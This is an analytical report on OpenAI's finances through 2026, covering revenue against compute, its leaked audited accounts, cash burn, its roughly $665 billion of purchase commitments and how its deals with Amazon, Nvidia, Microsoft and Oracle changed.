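Other companies provide some of the missing variation. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's xAI had 600,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents (a measure of computing power based on a widely used Nvidia chip) at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. xAI's revenue for the year was only about $500 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. It therefore had more than a third of OpenAI's computing power but about 4% of its revenue. The machines were worth far more to Anthropic, which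 already had customers for them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent one data centre and part of another.

Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, outgrew its compute. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that its annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Its cloud bill reportedly grew only 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025. By April 2026 its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. OpenAI had just estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026, in a memo that Kim describes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Anthropic was therefore earning between $7.5 billion per gigawatt, if it already had all 4 GW in April, which is unlikely, and $21 billion, if it still had 1.4 GW. Either way, its revenue per gigawatt had risen, probably because customers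 wanted its coding tools. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its share, so their revenue levels are not strictly comparable, but this doesn't explain Anthropic's growth.

Compute therefore seems to limit revenue when customers are already waiting, and to have little effect when they are not. OpenAI plausibly had customers waiting. It could show this by publishing whether sales slowed when a new site opened late for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a delayed grid connection. It could also raise usage limits for a random sample of subscribers and measure how many stayed or bought a more expensive plan. The effect of research compute is harder to test, because research compute reaches customers only through better models. At Davos, Friar said that more compute would have brought some models forward by 6, 12 or even 18 months, but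 she gave no evidence that outsiders could check.

Even if she was right about the cause, more revenue does not necessarily mean more profit. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its capacity averaged about 1.25 GW if it grew steadily, so each gigawatt cost about $13 billion and brought in a little over $10 billion. Half the spending went to research, so the part that served customers may well have covered its cost. But OpenAI cannot stop research without falling behind, so its lenders and investors have to judge whether an additional gigawatt will eventually earn more than it costs, research included.

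### Why revenue could be both $20 billion and $13 billion

The $20 billion is an annualized figure from the end of 2025. Revenue for the calendar year was about $13 billion, because sales were much lower in the earlier months. OpenAI took in $4.3 billion in the first half, or about $0.7 billion a month, according to a news report that Warren cited in her letter to Altman. Its annualized revenue in August was $13 billion, or $1.1 billion a month, according to You and Bye. By December it was bringing in about $1.7 billion a month.

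Friar told the Davos panel that she preferred the annualized figure because it showed "the true load of the business", meaning the computing power OpenAI needed to sustain it. That figure suits capacity planning and comparison with year-end gigawatts, but not judging whether OpenAI could pay its 2025 bills, which it had to meet from $13 billion of revenue plus investors' money.

Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI spent $22 billion in 2025 against sales of $9 billion, losing 69 cents on every dollar of revenue. These figures are inconsistent, because spending of $22 billion and a loss of 69 cents per dollar imply revenue of $13 billion, which makes $9 billion the loss rather than the sales.

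### How people received the post

Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* (2026) read the post as arguing that OpenAI's infrastructure spending was disciplined, but doubted that customers would like being charged by results, one of OpenAI's future sources of revenue. SiliconANGLE took the passage about tranches to mean that OpenAI tied data-centre investment to growth milestones. Tom's Hardware was more sceptical, calling Friar's claims about caution "strong statements, but ripe for analysis" and suggesting that a cynic would see them as damage control before a stock market listing.

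The cash forecasts then in circulation explain the suspicion. According to The Decoder, OpenAI projected in the third quarter of 2025 that it would burn $9 billion that year, $17 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027, $47 billion in 2028 and $8 billion in 2029. The total is close to the $115 billion that Fortune had reported in November. Within weeks of Friar's post, OpenAI had raised its 2026 forecast to $25 billion.

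Around the same time, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted in the New York Times that OpenAI could run out of money "over the next 18 months", as Futurism reported. OpenAI would burn about $34 billion in that time, according to its own forecasts. HSBC had counted $17.5 billion of available cash and $24 billion of unused facilities, so if OpenAI raised nothing more, its money would run out only slightly later than Mallaby predicted. But Friar told the Davos panel that the company had raised $41 billion in a single funding round the year before, so the prediction depended on whether investors would do that again.

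Jessica Lessin, who moderated the Davos panel, asked Friar about critics who thought circular deals were adding risk to the system. Friar replied that the criticism implied demand was not real. She said she completely refuted that idea, and pointed out that the heaviest users consumed seven times as many tokens as average ones. Her reply answered the complaint that supplier money inflates sales, but not Lessin's question about the risk to suppliers that had also invested in OpenAI.

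Friar also told the panel that the $500 billion Stargate programme was "well over halfway in terms of getting that built up". Half of that, $250 billion, would pay for more than 6 GW at about $38 billion per gigawatt, which is over three times the total capacity OpenAI was then using. She must therefore have been counting sites that were planned or under construction.

At the same event, Friar defended OpenAI's new advertising plans as part of a "strong business model", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). About 95% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Showing them ads would earn revenue from computing power that OpenAI was already paying for, so if the plan worked, revenue would grow faster than compute, breaking the pattern in her post.

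After Davos that week, Friar also wrote of a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what most people and companies use it for, as Estrada (2026) reported in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*. She wrote that finance chiefs believed in AI but wanted a return on investment, clean data and simpler systems before deploying it. More data centres would not give them any of these, so this theme fitted awkwardly with the idea that compute was holding OpenAI back. OpenAI could be short of capacity for programmers and still have trouble persuading a bank to use the AI it had bought, but only the programmers' demand would justify building faster. Estrada also quoted Friar telling Fox that a stock market listing was "a question of when".

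### Flexible contracts for sites that take years to build

At the growth rate Friar gave, it is hard for OpenAI to follow demand closely. If capacity triples every year and a data centre takes two years to build, OpenAI has to arrange nine times its current capacity now to stay on course, or about 17 GW starting from 1.9 GW. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was lower, at "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, but even 12 GW is more than six times what it had when she wrote. OpenAI could not tell from current demand whether customers would want that much.

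Committing in stages can solve part of this problem. Land, power and buildings take the longest, while chips cost more and are installed last. Epoch AI attributes 60% of a data centre's total cost to its servers. OpenAI could commit to the site early and decide on the chips a few months before the building is ready, when it knows much more about demand. But if it declined the chips, its partners would be left with an empty building and a loan, and they would be less willing to build the next one unless OpenAI had paid for the right to decline.

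OpenAI might also pass unwanted capacity to another company, as xAI did, if its contracts allow it. This works well in a shortage, when Anthropic and others are looking for machines. In a glut, OpenAI's rivals would be offering spare capacity too.

A venture capitalist who backs one of OpenAI's rivals called the company "the WeWork story on steroids" in The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026*. WeWork, which also owned few of its buildings, signed long leases on offices and rented out desks for much shorter periods, so it still owed rent when customers left. Most ChatGPT subscribers can cancel month to month. By the end of March 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI had about $665 billion of off-balance-sheet purchase commitments, mostly for computing power.

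## What the leaked accounts showed in June 2026

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft S-1, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. In the brief announcement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI wrote, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it."

About a week later, OpenAI's accounts leaked. Ed Zitron, an independent journalist and well-known critic of the AI boom, obtained the audited figures for 2024 and 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. The Information, a technology news site, then reported on the company's finances as of March 31, 2026. Until then, outsiders had judged Friar's light balance sheet mostly from press releases and forecasts.

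### Why OpenAI had several different losses

The table uses the figures in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The "other items" line is the amount needed to make the published totals agree.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
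| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Administration | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| **Operating loss** | **8.78** | **20.92** |
| Charge for revaluing investors' rights | not given | 41.55 |
| Other items, such as interest | 0.06 loss | 2.12 gain |
| **Net loss** | **8.84** | **60.35** |
| Part assigned to other owners | 3.74 | 21.82 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **5.09** | **38.53** |

OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025, while its costs grew 2.7-fold to $34 billion. Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year* notes that the operating loss therefore fell from 237% of revenue to 160%. The loss still more than doubled in dollars, and each additional dollar of revenue came with about $2.30 of additional costs.

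OpenAI spent more on research in 2025 than it received from customers, but research doesn't explain the whole loss. Revenue exceeded the direct cost of serving customers by $5.6 billion, while sales, marketing and administration cost $7.3 billion, so OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion even without research spending.

The accounts also showed that OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue was real, as Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* noted. Zitron had used leaked Azure figures to accuse OpenAI of greatly exaggerating its sales.

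The $41.55 billion charge arose largely from accounting rules rather than from running an AI company. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its investors received rights that could later convert into equity, instead of ordinary shares. *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (Malik, 2026) explains that US accounting rules treat such rights as a liability, which OpenAI had to revalue as its own valuation rose. If an investor paid $10 billion for rights that were worth $25 billion a year later, OpenAI would record a $15 billion loss without paying out any cash. The charge also covers a warrant. A source told the Financial Times that the charge came to about $30 billion and should not recur, though the source may have counted only the part that fell on OpenAI's own shareholders.

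The difference between $60.35 billion and $38.53 billion is harder to explain. A company that controls a subsidiary counts all of the subsidiary's revenue and losses, then assigns part of the result to its other owners. OpenAI assigned these owners $17.87 billion under one heading and $3.95 billion under another. Zitron declined to guess why. The larger amount probably reflects the old structure, in which investors held interests in a for-profit business that a nonprofit controlled.

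The operating loss is the figure to use for judging whether customers cover the cost of running OpenAI. The $38.53 billion is the loss attributable to OpenAI's own shareholders, and it would have been smaller if investors had valued the company less highly. It does not measure how much cash OpenAI used, although Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* treated it as a "burn rate".

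The Financial Times also reported a loss of only $8 billion, which excludes the restructuring charge and other non-cash items. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), those items include employees' stock and computing credits from Microsoft. Ars Technica attributed the difference to the restructuring charge alone, but that can't be right for the company as a whole, because without the charge OpenAI still had a net loss of $18.8 billion before any of that loss was assigned to other owners.

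The $8 billion is a reasonable estimate of the cash OpenAI used in 2025, and it is close to the $9 billion the company had projected. But it understates what the business costs because it excludes employees' stock and computing covered by credits. Stock gives employees part of the company, and OpenAI would have to find the cash if they wanted to be paid that way instead. It will also have to pay for computing once its credits run out. The January reports of $22 billion in spending and a $9 billion loss probably left out similar items, which would explain why the audited costs were $12 billion higher.

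### How much cash it had

OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion of assets, almost half of it in cash. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*, it had $40 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly, which is about four fifths of its assets.

The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, compared OpenAI's $25 billion of cash with its operating loss and concluded that the cash would last about a year. That understates the company's position, because it leaves out the securities and counts costs that OpenAI did not pay in cash. If OpenAI had kept burning through $8 billion to $9 billion a year, its $40 billion of cash and securities would have lasted more than four years.

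But OpenAI expected to burn cash faster than that. Cape Fear Advisors cites projections of $25 billion to $27 billion for 2026 and $57 billion to $63 billion for 2027, which would have exhausted the $40 billion in about March 2027. New investment postponed that date. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities, even after burning a reported $3.7 billion that quarter (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*). It must have taken in about $37 billion during those three months, mostly from a $122 billion funding round it announced in March.

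### Half of all costs went to Microsoft

OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total costs. Of that, $10.59 billion was for research, which Zitron takes to mean mostly training models, and $6.05 billion was for serving customers. The rest, about $0.57 billion, went to marketing and administration. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Microsoft received 55% of OpenAI's spending on research and 81% of its spending on serving customers.

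The $17.2 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft may include a share of revenue as well as payments for computing power. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* describes a partnership under which Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue. On 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, a full 20% would be about $2.6 billion. If the $17.2 billion includes that share, OpenAI paid Microsoft about $14.6 billion for everything else.

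At the end of the year OpenAI also owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, about eleven weeks of payments. Unpaid bills are liabilities, though accountants do not usually call them debt. OpenAI had no debt, but the phrase "zero liabilities" in the headline of ChainCatcher's *OpenAI's confidential IPO documents revealed* (2026) is wrong.

Microsoft also paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025, and SoftBank paid it $867 million, so two large shareholders supplied about 9% of its revenue. This is a small amount of circular financing compared with what critics had feared from the Nvidia plan, and losing it would not have changed OpenAI's finances much.

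Friar had described contracts that were flexible across providers, but in 2025 OpenAI still relied mainly on one, Microsoft. This changed modestly in the first quarter of 2026, when related parties (investors and others with close ties to a company) received 72% of OpenAI's spending on serving customers and 45% of its total spending. Microsoft is one of those parties, so its share of the spending on serving customers must have fallen from 81% to 72% or less.

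OpenAI also paid $488 million of its computing bills in equity during that quarter, according to ChainCatcher. Paying in equity saves cash and so makes OpenAI's cash burn look lower, but it also gives suppliers a larger stake in the customer they depend on.

### The balance sheet at the end of March 2026

OpenAI's accounts at March 31, 2026 showed about $665 billion of purchase commitments, no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. Capital expenditure for the quarter was only $46 million. The Next Web, reporting on The Information's findings, noted that the software company Salesforce spent more. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $46 million would pay for about 1.2 megawatts of data centre capacity. OpenAI was using about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, roughly 1,600 times as much.

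These figures confirm what Friar had written about OpenAI owning little and borrowing nothing. They also include the commitments she left out, which are almost 900 times the lease liabilities.

Future services and leases that have not begun do not count as liabilities, and some of the $665 billion may be for such leases. But OpenAI was already using a great deal of computing power, and ordinary multi-year leases for that capacity would have created liabilities far above $750 million. So it must have been treating nearly all of that capacity as a service.

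That treatment depends on a judgment about who controls the machines. OpenAI specifies some of the chips and racks, and at Abilene it is the main user. If an auditor or the SEC decided that OpenAI controlled one gigawatt of capacity rented for five years at the Oracle contract's average price, the company might have to record a liability of up to roughly $50 billion on its balance sheet, even though its bills would stay the same.

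OpenAI also appears to be more than a tenant at some sites. ChainCatcher reports that OpenAI consolidates a data-centre joint venture and assigns nearly $5 billion of the venture's accounting losses to outside partners. Companies normally consolidate ventures they have power over, so OpenAI may have more control over its infrastructure than "partnering rather than owning" suggests. The venture's losses are hard to reconcile with no debt and so little capital expenditure, and ChainCatcher does not explain them or say what period they cover.

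### Neither debt nor hidden

The Next Web described the $665 billion as "hiding off the books", and others use the same language about the whole industry. In *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, Stanciuc (2026) reports on a study of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Stanciuc compares the companies' methods to those that brought down Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001, but says that everything the five companies did was legal.

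A purchase commitment differs from debt because the supplier still has to deliver something. If a borrower fails right after taking a $10 billion loan, the bank is owed the full $10 billion. If a customer fails after signing a $10 billion contract but before receiving any computing, the supplier still has the capacity. If it can resell that capacity for $7 billion, it loses $3 billion. If the supplier never finishes the data centre, the customer will generally owe nothing for it.

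While OpenAI stays in business, though, its commitments can strain its finances much as debt would, because a $13 billion take-or-pay bill requires as much cash as a $13 billion loan payment. Lenders and investors are right to count the commitments when judging whether the company can pay, as long as they don't add them to suppliers' debts. Some of the $1.65 trillion that Nikkei found is for buildings where the five companies will serve OpenAI, so adding OpenAI's $665 billion would count part of the same capacity twice.

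Calling OpenAI's commitments "hidden" is also misleading. The public could not see them because the company was privately held, not because its accounting concealed them from investors or auditors.

The $665 billion figure has also caused confusion because *An Eye on OpenAI*, a research note from the data company PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026), gives it as OpenAI's projected cash burn through 2030. Cash burn is net of revenue, so it cannot be the same thing as a total of contracts. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July OpenAI was planning to spend $856 billion on compute, so $665 billion was not a ceiling on future spending either.

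### Checking the total against suppliers' accounts

OpenAI's commitments should appear as contracted backlog at its suppliers, several of which publish accounts. Microsoft's accounts provide the best check. According to the investment research firm Zacks, Microsoft's backlog from business customers was $392 billion at the end of September 2025, not including OpenAI's new $250 billion Azure purchase. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows that the backlog was $625 billion three months later.

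Microsoft's management also took a question in January 2026 about OpenAI making up 45% of that backlog, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of the call. That share is about $281 billion, which equals the $250 billion plus $31 billion that could plausibly come from older contracts. Microsoft reported a total backlog of $627 billion as of March 31, 2026, the date of OpenAI's balance sheet. If OpenAI's part had barely changed by then, Microsoft accounted for about two fifths of the $665 billion.

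OpenAI probably cannot cancel its Azure contract freely, because Microsoft includes the contract in its backlog. Under US accounting rules, a supplier generally cannot count revenue in its backlog if the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. OpenAI could still have the right to delay the contract or to pay a fee and leave.

Amazon's figures are less specific. AWS had a backlog of $496 billion in mid-2026, about two and a half times the level a year earlier, and VectorShift links Amazon's chip business to large commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. CoreWeave had $99.4 billion of contracted business in March 2026, and OpenAI's $22.4 billion of contracts could make up at most 23% of it.

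AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) uses suppliers' filings and company announcements to count $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts by November 2026. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion, Microsoft for $250 billion, and CoreWeave and Cerebras together for $42.4 billion. The remaining $138 billion or so is presumably for Amazon. The total includes contracts at their maximum size and does not appear to subtract computing that OpenAI has already used, so it should be somewhat higher than the figure in OpenAI's accounts. It is about 10% higher.

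OpenAI's purchase commitments in March 2026 came to $665 billion, less than half of the $1.4 trillion that Altman announced in 2025. The cloud contracts alone nearly account for the $665 billion, so it can include little of the cost of the 26 GW of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing sites for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, reported a backlog in September that does not match the leaked accounts. The backlog was about $439 billion, more than 2,000 times the company's 2025 revenue, though SB Energy calls the figure "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions". *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company expected to earn only about $1 billion of this within 24 months. Together with the Microsoft and Oracle contracts, $439 billion would bring the total to about $1 trillion, so much of SB Energy's backlog must come from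 other customers, depend on conditions or date from after March.

Suppliers often do not have to name OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors explains that US rules require a company to disclose a customer that provides at least 10% of a single year's revenue. A customer that has promised billions but has not started paying may not reach that threshold. The supplier must report its total backlog, but investors may not be able to tell whether it depends on fifty customers or one.

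### Whether the commitments are too large

The $665 billion is 51 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue and 29 times its annualized revenue for the first quarter of 2026 ($22.8 billion). These ratios exaggerate the problem because they compare one year's revenue with many years' bills. Spread equally over five years, the bills would be $133 billion a year, almost six times the annualized revenue. Over ten years, they would be $66.5 billion a year, almost three times the annualized revenue.

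If OpenAI's revenue grew at the slowest rate consistent with Altman's 2025 forecast and then stayed flat after 2030, the company would take in about $1 trillion from 2026 to 2033. Its computing commitments would use two thirds of that, leaving about $335 billion for salaries, marketing and any further computing. That is demanding but possible if most of the bills come due late in the period.

Analysts disagree about when OpenAI's computing bills come due. Rolfes lists committed computing costs of $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028, when they would exceed the revenue of about $62 billion he projects for OpenAI. But another note from PitchBook (2026) puts payments to Oracle alone at $60 billion a year from 2027, which contradicts Rolfes's total for that year. His figure for 2026 also looks low, because OpenAI had already paid Microsoft more than $15 billion in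 2025.

PitchBook makes the strongest version of the critics' case in a note saying that OpenAI's commitments "do not flex downward. Revenue does." But the $1.15 trillion of obligations it applies this to includes announced chip deals and is almost $500 billion more than the accounts support. The description is too strong even for the cloud contracts. OpenAI can partly cancel its contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras, according to AIStockWire, and the terms for the other $688 billion are not public.

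In an October article, Cape Fear Advisors defends long contracts, prepayments and suppliers buying shares in their customers as common wherever companies have to build before they can earn revenue. It says a very large backlog beside very small revenue is normal before a project opens. Airlines order aircraft years in advance, and gas companies sign 20-year supply contracts before anyone builds the terminal.

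Microsoft's management gave investors a similar answer in January, according to Statementdog. OpenAI had signed multiyear contracts, and most GPU contracts covered the chips' whole useful life. Customers other than OpenAI made up 55% of the backlog, and that portion had grown 28% in a year.

OpenAI's contracts resemble those in other industries, but OpenAI differs from the usual buyer. A gas company's lenders usually want a customer that can already pay its bills from its own income. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar it earned in 2025, so its suppliers were relying on rapid growth or on investors. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was less alarmed by the leak than Zitron because it confirmed the large losses people already expected. That is fair for the 2025 losses, but OpenAI's commitments matter more for its future,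 and the leaks included much less information about them.

### What a public prospectus would add

A confidential filing lets the SEC comment on a company's draft before the public sees it. The company can then choose when to publish (Fortune, 2026), but it must do so at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

Rolfes expected OpenAI's prospectus to mention its main infrastructure contracts but not to give a single total without double-counting. He also expected no breakdown of revenue by customer type and no terms for the Microsoft partnership after 2030.

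Anthropic's prospectus suggests that he may have been too pessimistic about the contracts. The November 10, 2026, version lists about $900.9 billion in committed spending, including $451.2 billion for leases that had not begun by the end of September. Some of those leases depend on the landlord obtaining permits or finance. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Even the non-cancellable contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft let Anthropic leave if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also drop parts of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft does not deliver.

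Details like these would show how much of Friar's flexibility is real. A yearly payment schedule would also show whether costs peak in 2027, when OpenAI expects to burn more than twice as much cash as in 2026, or later, when its revenue may have caught up.

OpenAI warned in its June announcement that a listing "may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety, according to Sacra.

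## How the contracts, spending targets and strategy changed, February to September 2026

The leaked accounts showed the size of OpenAI's commitments but not the terms for getting out of them. OpenAI and its partners changed several of the deals between February and September 2026, which offers some indirect evidence about those terms. Unsigned plans changed quickly, but no signed purchase is known to have shrunk, and OpenAI's contract with Amazon more than tripled.

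### Who paid for the $122 billion round

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Other investors then joined, and OpenAI closed the round on March 31 at $122 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026).

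Amazon and Nvidia, which supply OpenAI with computing power and chips, provided $80 billion, about two thirds of the total. With SoftBank, which develops data centres for OpenAI, their share was 90%. About $12 billion came from other investors, including Microsoft, venture capital firms, asset managers and individuals, whose investments through their banks totalled more than $3 billion.

A supplier can afford to pay more for OpenAI's shares than other investors, because it also profits from OpenAI's orders. The $852 billion valuation is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's worth than if pension funds had supplied most of the money.

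OpenAI called the $122 billion "committed capital", but judging by its cash at the end of March, it had received no more than about $37 billion. Another $35 billion, most of Amazon's share, depends on OpenAI either listing on the stock market or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The public versions of Amazon's filings leave out the exact conditions. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI* cites reports that the milestone may be artificial general intelligence. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, which delayed one of the two events that would release Amazon's $35 billion.

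OpenAI still had no need to borrow. It expanded its bank credit line to about $4.7 billion and left it unused.

### Amazon's investment came with an order

On the day Amazon agreed to invest, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion with AWS over eight years, on top of the $38 billion it had promised in November. The new spending includes about 2 GW of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. The investment and the purchases are legally linked. EcomCrew reports that Amazon no longer has to invest the remaining $35 billion if the companies end their collaboration agreement.

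Amazon's first $15 billion equals 15% of the new order, and the full $50 billion would equal half. By that measure, the deal could be more circular than the Nvidia plan critics attacked in 2025, under which Nvidia would have funded between a fifth and just over a third of its own sales.

OpenAI may be getting a good price. If the whole $100 billion buys 2 GW for eight years, OpenAI would pay $6.25 billion per gigawatt per year, less than half the average in its Oracle contract. The actual price is probably higher, because the capacity will arrive gradually and Amazon does not expect to start delivering its next chip, Trainium4, until 2027. But Amazon should spend less on chips it designs itself than on Nvidia's, and Amazon and OpenAI wrote that the agreement "lowers the cost" of running AI.

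This is good evidence for part of Friar's January claim, that OpenAI is flexible about "providers and hardware types", because the company was able to add a different kind of chip from a different supplier. In return, OpenAI took on new fixed commitments averaging $12.5 billion a year. It also made AWS the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that manage teams of AI agents. Amazon took on the risk that its shares in OpenAI would lose value.

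### Nvidia dropped one plan and then took on more risk

Nvidia's $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares replaced a 2025 letter of intent under which it might have invested up to $100 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped*. European Business Magazine's *Nvidia Ditches $100bn OpenAI Deal for $30bn Bet* called the change a retreat and reported that OpenAI would spend much of the money on Nvidia hardware anyway.

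OpenAI lost the prospect of another $70 billion, but it can now receive Nvidia's $30 billion before the machines are running. Under the old plan, Nvidia would have paid about $10 billion as each gigawatt went into service, so OpenAI would have needed 3 GW of working Nvidia systems to receive the same amount. Nvidia gave up the formal link between its investment and its sales.

The companies also announced that OpenAI would use 3 GW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to run models and 2 GW to train them. The total of 5 GW is half of the 10 GW in the letter of intent, and the companies did not say whether the other half was still planned.

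Nvidia took on a much larger role in August, when it agreed to back the first phase of an OpenAI project in Pike County, Ohio, with as much as $105 billion, according to the Bloomberg story *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). OpenAI arranged to secure up to roughly 8 GW there, with the first 800 MW due by 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 800 MW would cost about $30 billion, so either the first phase must be much larger than 800 MW or the $105 billion must also cover years of rent.

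Nvidia could have up to $135 billion at stake in OpenAI and its projects, more than under the plan it had supposedly retreated from. If its backing takes the form of a guarantee, Nvidia will protect lenders in the way Friar suggested in November 2025 that the government might. Nvidia's shareholders, rather than taxpayers, would then bear the loss if OpenAI could not pay, though Nvidia also profits from selling the chips.

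### What Microsoft gave up

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their partnership again on April 27 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud company, though it will usually launch them first on Azure. Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but that right is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's progress in AI. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products.

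Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes that last change as OpenAI's concession in the deal. The concession looks small, since Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in total in 2025, according to the leaked accounts.

The cap could be worth far more. Particle News, a news-summary site, reports that OpenAI will pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue until the payments total $38 billion. In July OpenAI forecast total revenue of $840 billion for 2026 to 2030, and 20% of that would be $168 billion. If the cap covers all payments from 2026 on, OpenAI would save up to $130 billion and would probably stop paying in 2028, after its first $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft would lose that much only if OpenAI grows as fast as it hopes, and would give up little if growth disappoints.

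The amendment also made OpenAI's other contracts more useful, because it let OpenAI move API customers' work to whichever supplier had room. Before April, only Azure could host the API, so OpenAI couldn't send that work to spare machines at Amazon.

OpenAI had negotiated more freedom over where to sell its products and how much revenue to share, but these changes did not reduce what it had to buy. Particle News reported that the $250 billion Azure purchase remained in place. This was OpenAI's largest known purchase commitment after its contract with Oracle.

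### The sites OpenAI left to other companies

In early March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to add about 600 MW at the data center site in Abilene, Texas. Two buildings there were already running, and six more under construction were due to bring the total to about 1.2 GW. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's compute infrastructure, said the company had decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

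Timing was probably a large part of the reason. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* cites a report by The Information that the expansion would not have electricity for about a year, by which time Nvidia would be selling Vera Rubin. The plan had been to install Vera Rubin's predecessor, Blackwell, which is much more expensive to run. At prices given by Columbia Business School, 600 MW of computing equipment costs about $17 billion, and OpenAI had good reason not to rent that much equipment if it would be a generation old when the site opened. Winter weather had also disrupted some of the cooling equipment and knocked part of the existing site offline for days.

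Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", but its statements were about the existing site and the wider 4.5 GW contract, neither of which had changed. The two companies had never signed the lease for the expansion.

Nvidia paid the developer, Crusoe, a $150 million deposit to hold the space and tried to interest Meta in it, reportedly to keep AMD's chips out. By March 27 Microsoft had taken the project, with two more buildings and a 900 MW power plant (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

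OpenAI also scaled back its plans in Europe. On April 9 it paused Stargate UK, saying that the project would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reported that Google took the capacity of the London data centre. The neocloud Nscale owned both that site and one in Narvik, Norway, where OpenAI had planned to take about half of the 230 MW but did not complete the deal, according to Quartz (2026). On April 15 Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent another 30,000 Vera Rubin chips at Narvik, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

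OpenAI still plans to use the Norwegian machines, but by renting them from Microsoft, which a spokesperson said was cheaper, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. One likely reason is that OpenAI has already committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. If the Narvik rent counts towards that sum, renting through Microsoft adds nothing to OpenAI's commitments, whereas a contract with Nscale would have. Microsoft must now pay Nscale whether or not OpenAI uses the chips.

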